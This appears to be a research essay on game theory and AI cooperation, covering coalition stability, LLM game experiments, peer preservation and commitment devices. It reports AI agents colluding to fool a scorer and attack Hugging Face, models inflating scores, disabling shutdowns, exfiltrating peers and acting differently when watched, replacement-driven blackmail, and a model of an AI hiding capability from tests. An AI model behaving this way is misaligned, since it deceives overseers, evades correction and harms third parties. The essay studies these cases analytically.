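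As models captured more territory, nearly all of them rated their relations with the other players as increasingly hostile; Claude Opus 4 was the exception. This fits the prediction that stronger members have less use for allies, but a player near victory also has good reason to expect attacks. OpenAI's o3 clearly outscored Kimi K2 when players couldn't send messages, but the two scored about the same when they could. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, a strong player gave up some of its advantage for the sake of its alliances, though Kimi K2 may instead have gained more from being able to talk.

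#### A game that requires betrayal

Four game theorists, including John Nash, designed the game So Long Sucker in 1950. Four players place coloured chips on piles and try to capture them. Players who run out of chips need help from others to stay in, so they form alliances, but only one player can win. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, a self-published study from early 2026, had four models play 146 games against one another and then invited the public to play against teams of three models. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports these win rates:

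| Model | 3 chips each | 5 chips each | 7 chips each | Against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 40% | 20% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 40% | 70% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19% | 15% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 3.5% |

Gemini did best in the longest games, which lasted about 55 turns and gave alliances more time to form and break. It won 70 per cent of them, compared with the 25 per cent expected if all players were equal. An earlier version of the write-up reported 90 per cent, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

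Gemini's best-known trick was to offer to hold an ally's chips in an "alliance bank" and return them once the board was clear. In one game it announced on turn 17 that the bank had closed, and then won. An ally who reasoned backwards from the end of the game would have seen that the chips were due back only after victory, when Gemini would have no reason to return them.

When four copies of Gemini played 16 games against each other, they mentioned taking turns, or "rotation", 377 times, compared with 12 mentions in the other 146 games, and they never mentioned a bank. The study concludes that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits the weak. The talk of rotation does suggest that the copies cooperated more, at least for part of each game, though only one of them could win. The absence of banks is weaker evidence, because the other 146 games had only 23 mentions, a rate that would produce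 just two or three in 16 games. The study also notes that each copy won about a quarter of the games, but identical players would average that even if they betrayed each other constantly.

People won 88 per cent of the 605 games they completed against the models. Three AIs facing one strong human player had an obvious reason to work together, at least until that person was out. But when an AI could remove another player's chip, it chose another AI's chip 86 per cent of the time. Two of its three opponents were AIs, so random choices would have given about 67 per cent.

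Fear of what would follow could explain this, as it explains why Four won't help Five. But the models may also just have played badly. Only about a tenth of the sessions people opened ended in a completed game. Using copies of one model did not help the AIs. People won 93 per cent of 207 games against teams of three Kimi K2s, compared with 84 and 88 per cent against the two mixed teams that played most often.

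#### Voting out an ally

Elimination games, modelled on the television show *Survivor*, make it easier to see when an alliance breaks. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), seven models talk in private, make public speeches and vote one player out in each of five rounds. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. Over 999 games with 49 models, GPT-5.5 was clearly the strongest player. It won 68 of its 152 games, or 45 per cent, compared with the 14 per cent expected by chance.

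A sample game that Murphy published follows the theory closely. In round one, the players XTFR and ZJLW agreed not to vote against each other. By round three, XTFR had a similar agreement with another player, PXBB. The three voted together to remove one member of a rival pair, and the other member went out in round four, leaving only the three allies. In round five, XTFR and PXBB both voted against ZJLW. XTFR then told the jury that voting against a close ally proved its commitment to principle, but the jury chose PXBB.

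The alliance ended once it had no rivals left. Each of the three had one vote, and this equality made it safe for two to expel the third, because neither finalist could then vote out the other. But the rules forced somebody out in every round, so we can't tell from this game whether the three would have shared a victory if allowed. It was also a single game, and the models received no reward for winning.

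Allies in these games can be quite reliable before the end. *SocialGym* (2026) compared what three OpenAI models said about their alliances in two elimination games with how they then voted. GPT-5-mini kept 98 per cent of 322 declarations that another player was its ally, while the older GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini kept 83 and 90 per cent of far fewer declarations. The three models kept between 81 and 92 per cent of their declarations about joint votes. These rates are far higher than in Diplomacy, probably because players lose little by voting against somebody else while there are still plenty of other targets. The last few votes put an alliance under strain, and an average over all rounds doesn't show them separately.

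Players in *Agent Island* also have a reason to treat the players they expel well, because the expelled players form the jury that decides who wins. In final votes between models from different companies, jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own company. The effect was about 16 points for OpenAI's models and too small to detect for Anthropic's. The players had anonymous names, so a juror may just have found arguments in its own style more convincing. Either way, the preference is too small to make models from one company vote reliably as a bloc.

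### When a group of AIs no longer needs people

Byrnes worried that AIs could agree to take what people own and share it among themselves. According to the theory of self-enforcing coalitions, the AIs would make such an agreement only if they also expected to be safe from one another afterwards.

Suppose three AIs have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and people act as one party. Nobody needs anyone else's work any more, so only the division of resources matters. The outcome depends on people's power in a surprising way:

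| People's power | Who remains | People's share |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | People alone | 100% |
| 10 | All three AIs | 0% |
| 2 | People and the AIs with 3 and 4 | 22% |
| 0.5 | All three AIs | 0% |

If people have a power of 10, they are in the same position as Ten, too strong to be a safe partner but too weak to rule. If they have 2, the two weaker AIs would rather have them as a third partner than the AI with 5, because a weaker partner takes a smaller share. If they have 0.5, they are too weak to keep the balance in that group. The AI with 4 would have more than half of the group's power and would expel the others, so the AI with 3 won't join it.

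The third row offers little comfort, because if people's power fell gradually from 13, the three AIs could expel them as soon as it dropped below 12, long before it reached 2. In this model, people are in most danger just after they lose the ability to overrule all the AIs together, even though they are still much stronger than any one AI.

The number of AIs and their relative power can change this. Suppose there are four AIs, each with a power of about 1, and people have 3.1. All four AIs would have to act together to expel people, because three would have only 3 of the total 7.1. But afterwards three of the four would expel the other one. The AI that expects to be expelled refuses to take part, so people keep their place. They are safe because the AIs can't trust one another, so it matters a great deal whether AIs can make binding promises to each other.

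The model leaves out anything people produce. In Mohseni's terms, it describes a world where the AIs' independence (θ) has already reached 1. Below that, the AIs would also lose some output by expelling people, so they would benefit only if they gained more than this from their larger shares. The model also assumes that every party cares only about its own share. An AI that cared about people might refuse to expel them even when it could do so safely.

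### When the AIs no longer need one another

Once people are no longer involved, or if they never were, the three AIs with powers of 3, 4 and 5 can divide the spoils peacefully as long as they all look ahead and none of their powers changes much. This doesn't require any of them to care about the others or value fairness.

Members can also protect their shares if they can do damage before they are expelled. In the licence example, two agents gain 15 each by expelling the third. If the third can first destroy more than 30 of the licence's 90, less than 60 is left, and the other two get less than the 30 each they already had. Outsiders or remaining members could also punish an expulsion, as Kramár and colleagues' agents punished broken agreements, if enough of them are left to do it.

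Whether copies of a single model have anything to fight over depends on what each copy wants. If they all want the same outcome and don't mind which copy controls the resources, expelling one gains the others nothing. If each wants resources for itself, being identical makes matters worse, because two exact equals can safely expel a third.

A peaceful division can break down in several ways. If Five's power grows by more than 40 per cent while the others' stays the same, it passes 7, and Five has a majority and can expel both of them. Growth of that size is modest among AIs that can improve themselves or buy more computing power. If Three fails for an unrelated reason, Five can expel Four at once. Two members might also merge or bind themselves to each other, and then they could expel the third without fear.

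Shortsightedness is dangerous too. If Four looks only one step ahead, it will help Five expel Three, because that raises its own share from 4/12 to 4/9. Five then takes everything. Looking ahead holds this coalition together, although it destroys cooperation in a game with a known last round. The models in Teo's experiment did not adjust their play as the end approached, so they might be loyal partners in a two-player contract but dangerous allies in a group of three.

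Further expulsions seem more likely over long periods, because an expulsion is permanent, while a peaceful division has to survive every shift in power. If each year brought a 5 per cent chance of a shift large enough to break the trio, the trio would have about a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. The members could improve those odds by sharing new technology and computing power so that none pulled ahead, but the strongest would have to agree even though it could gain more by refusing.

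## Do AI systems help partners who can give nothing back?

Members of a stable coalition don't turn on one another because each fears it could be next. That fear doesn't protect a partner who has no power and nothing left to offer. An agent that cooperates only for its own benefit would be expected to give up nothing for such a partner, unless someone who matters to it is watching. In 2026, however, researchers found AI agents taking risks for other AIs with little prospect of a return, both in a real security incident and in staged experiments.

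### Agents that gave up their own chances

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Many agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, so they pooled their efforts to learn how the automated scorer worked and how to fool it.

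Some of their experiments could ruin the chances of whichever agent ran them. Wijk and colleagues found a number of cases, without giving a total, in which an agent crashed or ended its own run while giving the others useful information. Agent 53927 volunteered to try something that might crash it permanently. It never reported back, and its record ends right after the attempt. Another agent promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail, then tried to delay, and others pressed it to keep its word because the result could save hundreds of agents. It decided to go ahead, but the investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

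Not every agent accepted such risks. Agent 49903 had prepared a test that would send information to the others after its own run ended, but it judged that the danger to its own task outweighed the benefit. It deleted the test minutes before submitting its answer.

Many of these agents had already seen their answer in a way they thought would disqualify them, so they put their own chance of passing near zero. They were wrong, because OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they feared, but their motives depend on how much they believed they were giving up.

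Suppose an agent thinks it has a chance s of passing, and that sacrificing its run would bring B extra passes to other agents on average. If its care for them is α, it should make the sacrifice when αB ≥ (1 − α)s, or

**α ≥ s/(s + B).**

A 1 in 200 chance of helping 100 agents makes B equal to 0.5. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of passing needs an α of only about 0.02 to make the sacrifice, while one with a 50 per cent chance needs 0.5. Most of the documented sacrifices are therefore weak evidence of strong care. Sacrifices by agents that still had a good chance of passing would be better evidence, but 49903, which seems to have been one of those agents, backed out.

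Exchange doesn't explain the help well either. The investigators saw a few explicit trades, but agents mostly shared their discoveries freely, and the investigators noticed no free-riding. Some agents posted information that could reach others only after the posters' own runs had ended. Still, most agents had selfish reasons to join in. Of 100 that joined the Hugging Face attack during its busiest hour, 97 mentioned wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 mentioned helping peers or returning favours.

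AI analysts produced these counts because the records were too long for people to read. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they studied. They may have made the agents look nobler than they were.

### Models that protected other models

A few months earlier, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) had tested whether models would protect another AI from being shut down. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers gave each one a routine task, such as grading another model's work or clearing files from a server. They also gave it information about how well it had worked with that other model, its peer, and made clear that following instructions would lead to the peer's shutdown or deletion.

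All eight models sometimes protected the peer. They inflated its scores, disabled its shutdown, copied it to another server, or complied only when they thought someone was monitoring them. The rate reached 99 per cent in some conditions. Dawn Song, who led the research, explained in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that nobody had told the models to protect anything.

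The main control varied the peer's record. Some models read that their peer had been cooperative, with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, while others read that it had been mediocre (5.2) or uncooperative (2.1). Models protected cooperative peers most, but they also protected some uncooperative ones. A surviving peer could return the favour, so models might have protected cooperative peers for their own benefit. That is a much less likely reason to protect a peer with a score of 2.1.

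This differs from Affonso's games, where Claude models almost never cooperated with defectors. One possible reason is that the peer here stood to lose far more than a few points. A partner's higher stakes should matter to an agent that cares about the partner, but not to one that strictly reciprocates.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026) repeated the parts of the experiment with the clearest results, using five of the models and 50 runs per condition. It mostly reproduced the effect of the peer's record. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but Gemini 3 Flash was more than 20 points off. Potter's team then reran Gemini with the same set-up and also got results that differed from its published ones. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

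The scenarios were also artificial. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR gave little weight to synthetic demonstrations of misbehaviour when it assessed AI companies' agents. A story in which a colleague is about to disappear may prompt a model to attempt a rescue when ordinary work would not. The Hugging Face incident is stronger evidence in this respect because nobody staged it, though it had no control group.

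#### When the model itself faces replacement

A model that learns it will be replaced is in something like the last round of a repeated game with the people who run it. They have no further use for it, and it has nothing more to gain by pleasing them. In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model worked as an email assistant and discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang treats such blackmail, along with espionage, as a stage between a single model protecting its own preferences and models protecting one another.

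Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and all of those models are now old. The results show that a model could act against people who were about to end their relationship with it, but they can't be used to estimate how often current models would.

Having a peer can also make a model more likely to protect itself. According to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the group behind the peer study, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of runs when it had information about a peer, but rarely did so otherwise. The newsletter uses "peer-preservation" only to describe what the models did, not to imply genuine intent.

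### Why might they help?

#### Rewards for the group

Training may have taught the agents to put the group first. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* suggests that OpenAI trained copies of the model together and rewarded each for the group's total score. Suppose five agents each have a 20 per cent chance of solving a task, so the expected total is one success. If one agent gives up its own chance to raise the other four to 30 per cent each, the expected total rises to 1.2. Training on the group's total would reinforce that sacrifice, which training on individual scores would discourage.

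OpenAI has used such rewards before, to train agents to play the team game Dota 2. A setting called "team spirit", from 0 to 1, determined how much each agent's reward depended on the team's average instead of its own result. That is close to setting α by hand. OpenAI has also confirmed that it trains agents to work together, and it believes that unauthorised collaboration began as a side effect. It hasn't confirmed that the agents in the incident shared a reward, so that part of the explanation is still a guess.

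The agents may instead have learned to do what other agents told them. A reader's comment under the same essay points out that helpers often work on small parts of a job without knowing how they serve the whole. An agent trained this way might accept a fatal assignment simply because it was an instruction. Similarly, in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Tel Aviv University sociology researcher Or Rubin suggests that models may give in to repeated pressure because developers train them to be agreeable.

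The incident partly supports both explanations. Recruiters pushed several agents into experiments that put those agents at a disadvantage, which fits obedience. But the first agents to set up tests for the group's benefit had not been assigned to do so, and some described their choice as altruistic.

#### Care for the partner

Potter's team suggests that the models may have a general reluctance to harm other agents (Fortune, 2026). This would explain why models also protected uncooperative peers, and why the two Claude models sometimes openly refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. An open refusal fits better with care for other agents than with a habit of cheating on evaluations.

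If models protect their peers because they care about them, that care is not very stable. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* found that more reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so. A settled concern for others shouldn't depend so much on how long a model thinks, although thinking longer may help a model notice what is at stake.

#### Imitation of human stories

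Models learn from human writing, much of it about loyalty and self-sacrifice. Rubin thinks models may be reproducing those patterns, and so does Potter's team. The agents in the hacking incident used the language of such stories. One authorised an experiment on condition that the volunteer accept "permadeath", a video-game term for a death that can't be undone.

It is hard to tell whether a model is imitating stories about helping or has a real disposition to help, because it could have acquired that disposition from the same stories. But a model that is only continuing a familiar plot should help less when the same choice is presented as a table of gains and losses.

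### Cooperation between copies

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a single OpenAI research model. Copies might cooperate even if they are entirely selfish, because each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will do.

Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It believes that whichever move it makes, the copy will make the same one with probability r.

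1. If it cooperates, it gets 3 when the copy matches and 0 when it doesn't, so it expects 3r.
2. If it defects, it gets 1 when the copy matches and 5 when it doesn't, so it expects r + 5(1 − r), or 5 − 4r.
3. Cooperating is better when 3r > 5 − 4r, which gives

**r > 5/7, or about 0.71.**

At r = 0.9, cooperating earns 2.7 on average and defecting earns 1.4. This comparison follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by the results an agent should expect given that it takes that action.

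Causal decision theorists object that the agent's choice doesn't affect the copy's. Suppose the copy will cooperate with probability q, whatever the agent does. Cooperating then earns an average of 3q, and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q, however likely the copy is to cooperate. The philosopher David Lewis took this side in 1979, holding that the agent's cooperation is a sign that the copy will cooperate too but doesn't cause it to.

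Evidential theorists answer that two copies get 3 each if they reason evidentially and 1 each if they reason causally. A causal theorist can accept this and still say that each copy would have done better by defecting, given what the other did. An experiment on AI could show which way a particular model reasons, but it couldn't settle which side is right, because the two sides disagree about what makes a choice rational.

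Copies that usually make the same move don't necessarily meet the condition. If two copies each cooperate at random 90 per cent of the time, their moves match in 82 per cent of games, which is above 5/7. But each copy would face a cooperator 90 per cent of the time whatever it chose, so it would expect 4.6 from defecting and only 2.7 from cooperating. To meet the condition, an agent's own choice has to be evidence of what its copy will choose. Ye and colleagues found that even a change of format can alter how a model plays, so different prompts weaken that link.

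This kind of cooperation also depends on the gains from cooperation. With general payoffs, the condition is

**r > (T − S)/[(T − S) + (R − P)].**

If R falls from 3 to 1.2, r must exceed 0.96. When R equals P, even a perfect copy gains nothing by cooperating.

The argument also gives an agent no reason to help a copy that has no move to make. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two copies can give up 1 so that the other gets 5. A selfish copy that knows it is the donor can only lose by giving, even on evidential reasoning, because the other copy isn't choosing anything. But if it chose a rule for both copies before the toss, giving would be worth (5 − 1)/2 = 2 on average and refusing would be worth nothing. An agent that keeps to the rule it would have chosen beforehand, which some decision theorists call updateless reasoning, would therefore give up the 1 for a copy that can never give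 anything back.

The agents' recorded reasoning shows little sign of this. Some teamed up with "exact duplicates", but they meant agents with the same exercise. They mostly explained their sacrifices by citing the group's benefit or how little they had to lose.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions, which researchers could test by changing one feature of a situation at a time:

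| Explanation | Agents should help more when | Would a powerless person get help? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on group rewards | They expect a larger benefit to the team | Only as a member of the team |
| Obedience | Others ask or press them harder | Only if someone asks |
| Care | The partner has more to lose | Yes |
| Imitation | The situation resembles a story of loyalty | If the story has a human victim |
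| Reasoning about copies | The partner decides as they do | No |

An experiment could give agents a good chance of passing their own tasks and let them give up that chance to help a stranger, without anyone asking or telling them to. Agents that help only out of obedience would then make no sacrifice. Researchers could vary whether the stranger is a copy of the agent, a different model or a person while keeping the stakes the same. They could also present each choice once as a story and once as bare numbers.

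The most direct way to test the group-reward explanation would be to examine training records. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. That question was outside the scope of the July investigation.

### Does the help extend to people?

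In tests of four models, *Peer Preservation in LLMs* replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score, and kept the work history the same. The models protected the person about as often as the AI, with no significant difference. This is evidence against both loyalty to fellow AIs and reasoning about copies as the main cause of the protection, at least for these models.

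With only 50 runs per condition, the comparison could easily have missed a real gap of 10 or 15 percentage points. The employee was also a colleague with a work history, not a stranger, and the model gave up nothing to protect the employee or the AI except obedience to its instructions. Most importantly, the model was deceiving the people who had given it the task. Even if models care about people and AIs alike, they may favour whoever is in visible danger over those who rely on them to report honestly.

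In the Hugging Face incident, people fared worse than AI peers. Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond what they were allowed to do, but very few held back. One agent objected when another proposed emailing a real researcher from a hacked account to ask for data, and the second agent dropped the idea. But in roughly 1,300 records, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents did so.

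## Can a promise bind a party that is growing stronger?

People who doubt that AI systems will care about them could instead ask the systems for promises while the systems still need human help. But a promise gives little protection if the party that made it will later be strong enough to break it without loss. Political scientists call this the commitment problem and have studied it mainly as a cause of war.

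James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers is that a rising state may sincerely offer its rival good terms today, but can demand more once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore attack now, even though both sides would prefer a lasting settlement. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traced the danger to large and rapid shifts in power, where the declining state stands to lose more than the rising state can give it today in compensation.

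### Why people might halt AI development at a loss

Suppose people can still halt AI development, but will lose that ability if they let it continue. The payoffs are:

| | People | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People halt development | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Development continues, no binding promise | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Development continues, binding promise of 4 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The AI would be willing to promise people 4, because it would keep 6 instead of the 1 it gets if they halt. But when the time comes to keep the promise, it can gain 3 more by leaving them only 1, and they can no longer do anything about it. People foresee this and halt, which wastes 6. A binding promise of any amount between 3 and 9 would have left both sides better off.

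Mohseni models the same choice in two periods. People and an AI first reach an agreement, which people can then freeze by halting development. If they don't, the two sides bargain again once the AI is more capable. People halt whenever they expect the later bargain to give them less than the first. So they have more reason to halt if the AI will be more independent or a stronger bargainer, or if a breakdown will hurt people more. If the AI can bind itself in advance to a later share, people halt only when no later share would be better for both sides.

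If an AI cares moderately about people, they can become more likely to halt even when halting leaves both sides worse off. In Mohseni's computed example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100, and its later independence and bargaining power vary across a grid. They do so in 65 per cent of cases if the AI doesn't care about them at all (α = 0), but in 86 per cent if α is 0.8. An AI that cares this much gives people all the resources in the first period, so they have more to lose by continuing.

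People need 30 per cent of the resources to be as well off later. At that share, an extra unit of resources is worth about 0.5 to them and 100 to the AI. Let α be the weight the AI gives to people's welfare and 1 − α the weight it gives to its own. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will leave people that share only if 0.5α ≥ 100(1 − α), which requires an α of at least about 0.995. The wasteful halts fall to 43 per cent of cases at α = 0.99 and disappear by α = 0.998.

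Mohseni advises people to build commitment devices, arrangements that prevent or penalize breaking a promise, while they can still halt development. In the example above, people get 3 today if they refuse a deal, and 6 if they accept an even split of the 6 that continuing development adds. Once they can't halt, they get only 1 by refusing, so the AI has no reason to promise them more than that. A device built after that point can still bind the AI, but probably to terms that are worse for people.

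People may not notice when this opportunity is about to close. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable AI may do better by hiding its ability, even if it cares about people. If continuing is worth 10 to the AI and tests catch 30 per cent of attempts to hide, trying to hide is worth 7 on average, so the AI gains by hiding whenever the burden of doing so is less than 7. Mohseni therefore advises against a rule of halting AIs just because they are capable.

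### Paying first and posting bonds

The AI could pay people before they give up the power to halt. They expect to get 1 later, so an advance of slightly more than 2 would make continuing better for them than halting. This advance would compensate people for the power they are about to lose, whereas Thompson's AI paid in advance to get people to produce something.

An AI that has only 1 to hand over today can't pay 2, and a loan would just be another promise. Slower development could solve this. Suppose development happens in two steps, and people could still halt after the first and get 2. The AI pays them slightly more than 1 before each step, and can afford the second payment because it has grown since the first. People end up with slightly more than 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so they never have a reason to halt. Powell's emphasis on rapid shifts suggests the same remedy, since a gradual shift leaves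 time to pay for each loss as it comes.

Once people have received their share of a deal, nobody has to enforce it, so they still benefit after the AI stops needing them. But their share has to be something the AI can't take back. A cured illness or a published vaccine formula is harder to take back than land or money in a bank.

A bond is something valuable that a party deposits and gets back only if it keeps its word. Suppose the mill's agent deposits 2.5 before the last flour delivery and forfeits it if the flour is bad. Cheating then earns 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, while honesty earns 3. The agent therefore sends good flour even though it will never deal with the bakeries again, as long as whoever holds the deposit can tell good flour from bad.

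To secure the promise of 4, the AI's bond must be worth more to it than the 3 it could gain by breaking its word. The bond must be larger if the AI might seize it. If the bond is worth 5, the holder needs a better than 60 per cent chance of keeping it from an AI that has become much stronger. An AI that owns only 1 today can't post such a bond, and a bond that looks large now may mean little to the AI once it is rich. The holder also needs a reason not to invent a breach and keep the bond.

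### Contracts and mediators

If someone can collect a penalty afterwards, nobody has to deposit anything. Suppose two agents in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2.5. If both defect, the penalties cancel out. An agent's own payoffs become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5 | 1 |

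Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does, even in a single round. Any penalty above 2 has this effect.

Andreas Haupt and colleagues gave learning agents contracts of this kind in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024). The agents could agree to binding transfers of reward that depended on each agent's actions. Haupt and colleagues proved that if the agents can see the whole state of the game and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium achieves the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, each agent's plan stays its best choice at every point in the game. They also tested the method in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. However, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues point out in *CoopEval* (2026) that such contracts can divide the gains very unequally.

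A mediator makes moves for players who delegate their decisions to it, following a rule everyone knows in advance. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that player. When the other player delegates, a player earns 3 by delegating too, but only 1 by defecting on its own. When the other player doesn't delegate, delegating earns the same as defecting. A selfish agent therefore never does worse by delegating.

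Contracts and mediators don't rely on future dealings, so both can work in a last round. Once there is nothing left to gain from cooperating, a contract signed earlier can still oblige the AI to pay people who are no longer useful, but the AI would gain nothing by delegating to a new mediator. Both devices need an enforcer that can overrule the stronger party. Mohseni argues that this enforcer would have to be either another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about people, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which amounts to a form of alignment.

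### Comparing the devices with language models

CoopEval compared contracts and mediators, which do not rely on future interactions, with two methods that do: repeated play with one partner and reputation among changing partners. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model was told to maximise its own points, and the moves had neutral labels. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

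They played four main games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** the usual game, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- **Public goods:** three players decide whether to contribute to a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally.
- **Traveller's dilemma:** two sellers choose prices from $2 to $5, and the cheaper one gains at the other's expense, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.
- **Trust game:** one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides whether to share the returns.

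In the repeated games, the models were told that there was an 80 per cent chance of another round, and they could see what had happened in the last three rounds. One version of reputation showed only the partner's record, while the other also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners, and so on. When the game used mediators or contracts, each model proposed one, all the players voted, and the winning proposal applied to a single round. A winning contract took effect only if every player then accepted it.

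These are average scores, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The scores for single games come from rescaling the published payoffs:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
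| Reputation, wider record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Every model except the old GPT-4o defected nearly all the time when there was no device to support cooperation. Contracts did best on average, but mostly because of their results in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Repetition did better than contracts in the trust game and almost as well in the prisoner's dilemma.

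The scores for contracts and mediators matter most for the end of a relationship, because those games had no next round. The models cooperated anyway, and mostly explained their choices in terms of their own payoffs. The repetition scores are weak evidence about endings, because the discount factor (δ) was always high enough to sustain cooperation. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger needs a δ of only 0.5, and the instructions gave 0.8. Additional tests with 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference, as the theory predicts for values above the threshold.

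Reputation did much worse here than in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiment. Tewolde's summary of the project in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests that models struggle to interpret raw histories when they have no agreed norm for judging them. Gossip messages already contain a judgement. The CoopEval models even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

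Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four devices can support full cooperation, a score of 1, among selfish players. Repetition and reputation with the wider record do so only if the chance of further rounds is high enough. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so agents still have to find the cooperative one. Weaker models often prevented this. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B frequently failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which largely explains why contracts scored higher than mediators.

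Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most. The average score rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediators or contracts, but fell to 0.02 without any of these. This is encouraging, though the simulated users could only choose among the same six models, none of which had been built to exploit the others.

Binding agreements can also enforce bad terms, so the terms of a commitment matter as well as its strength. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous under contracts. Claude's average comes from only three repetitions, which varied a great deal, so it doesn't establish how often this would happen.

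In all of these games, the researchers' software carried out the transfers and the mediators' moves automatically, so no model could hide its income, bribe the mediator or refuse to pay. The results show that language models can use a reliable enforcer, but the games didn't test whether any enforcer would stay reliable against an AI much stronger than itself.

### Programs that read each other's code

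AI agents might not need an outside enforcer if each could see how the other would decide. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined players who submit computer programs to play for them. Each program can read the other's text before it chooses. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

Both programs find a match and cooperate, so in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player gets 3. A player who submits a different program gets at most 1, because the other program then defects. Neither player can gain by changing its program, so they cooperate even though the game has only one round and nobody punishes defection afterwards. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support any outcome the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets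 at least the payoff the others could hold it down to.

Exact matching is fragile because one extra space in the text makes both programs defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of an agent written in C++ and another in Python, which would defect against each other just because their text differs.

#### A more robust program

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that responds to what its partner does instead of how its partner's code is written:

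1. With a small probability ε (epsilon), it cooperates immediately.
2. Otherwise, it runs the partner's program to see how the partner would act against it, and does the same.

If two such programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. The chain ends when a run cooperates immediately, which takes ten runs on average with ε = 0.1. Every earlier run copies that choice, so both programs always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat.

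If ε is too large, a partner can exploit the immediate cooperation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. A partner who always defects gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 3ε. As long as ε is at most 2/3, this is no more than the 3 it would get by cooperating. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 5 instead of 4, ε has to be at most 1/3, because above that a partner can gain by defecting some of the time.

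The program does not help a partner that has nothing to offer. If mutual cooperation yields no more than mutual defection, a defector does better than a cooperator at any ε above zero. Programs of this kind can sustain cooperation without future rounds, but only if mutual cooperation brings a gain in the present one.

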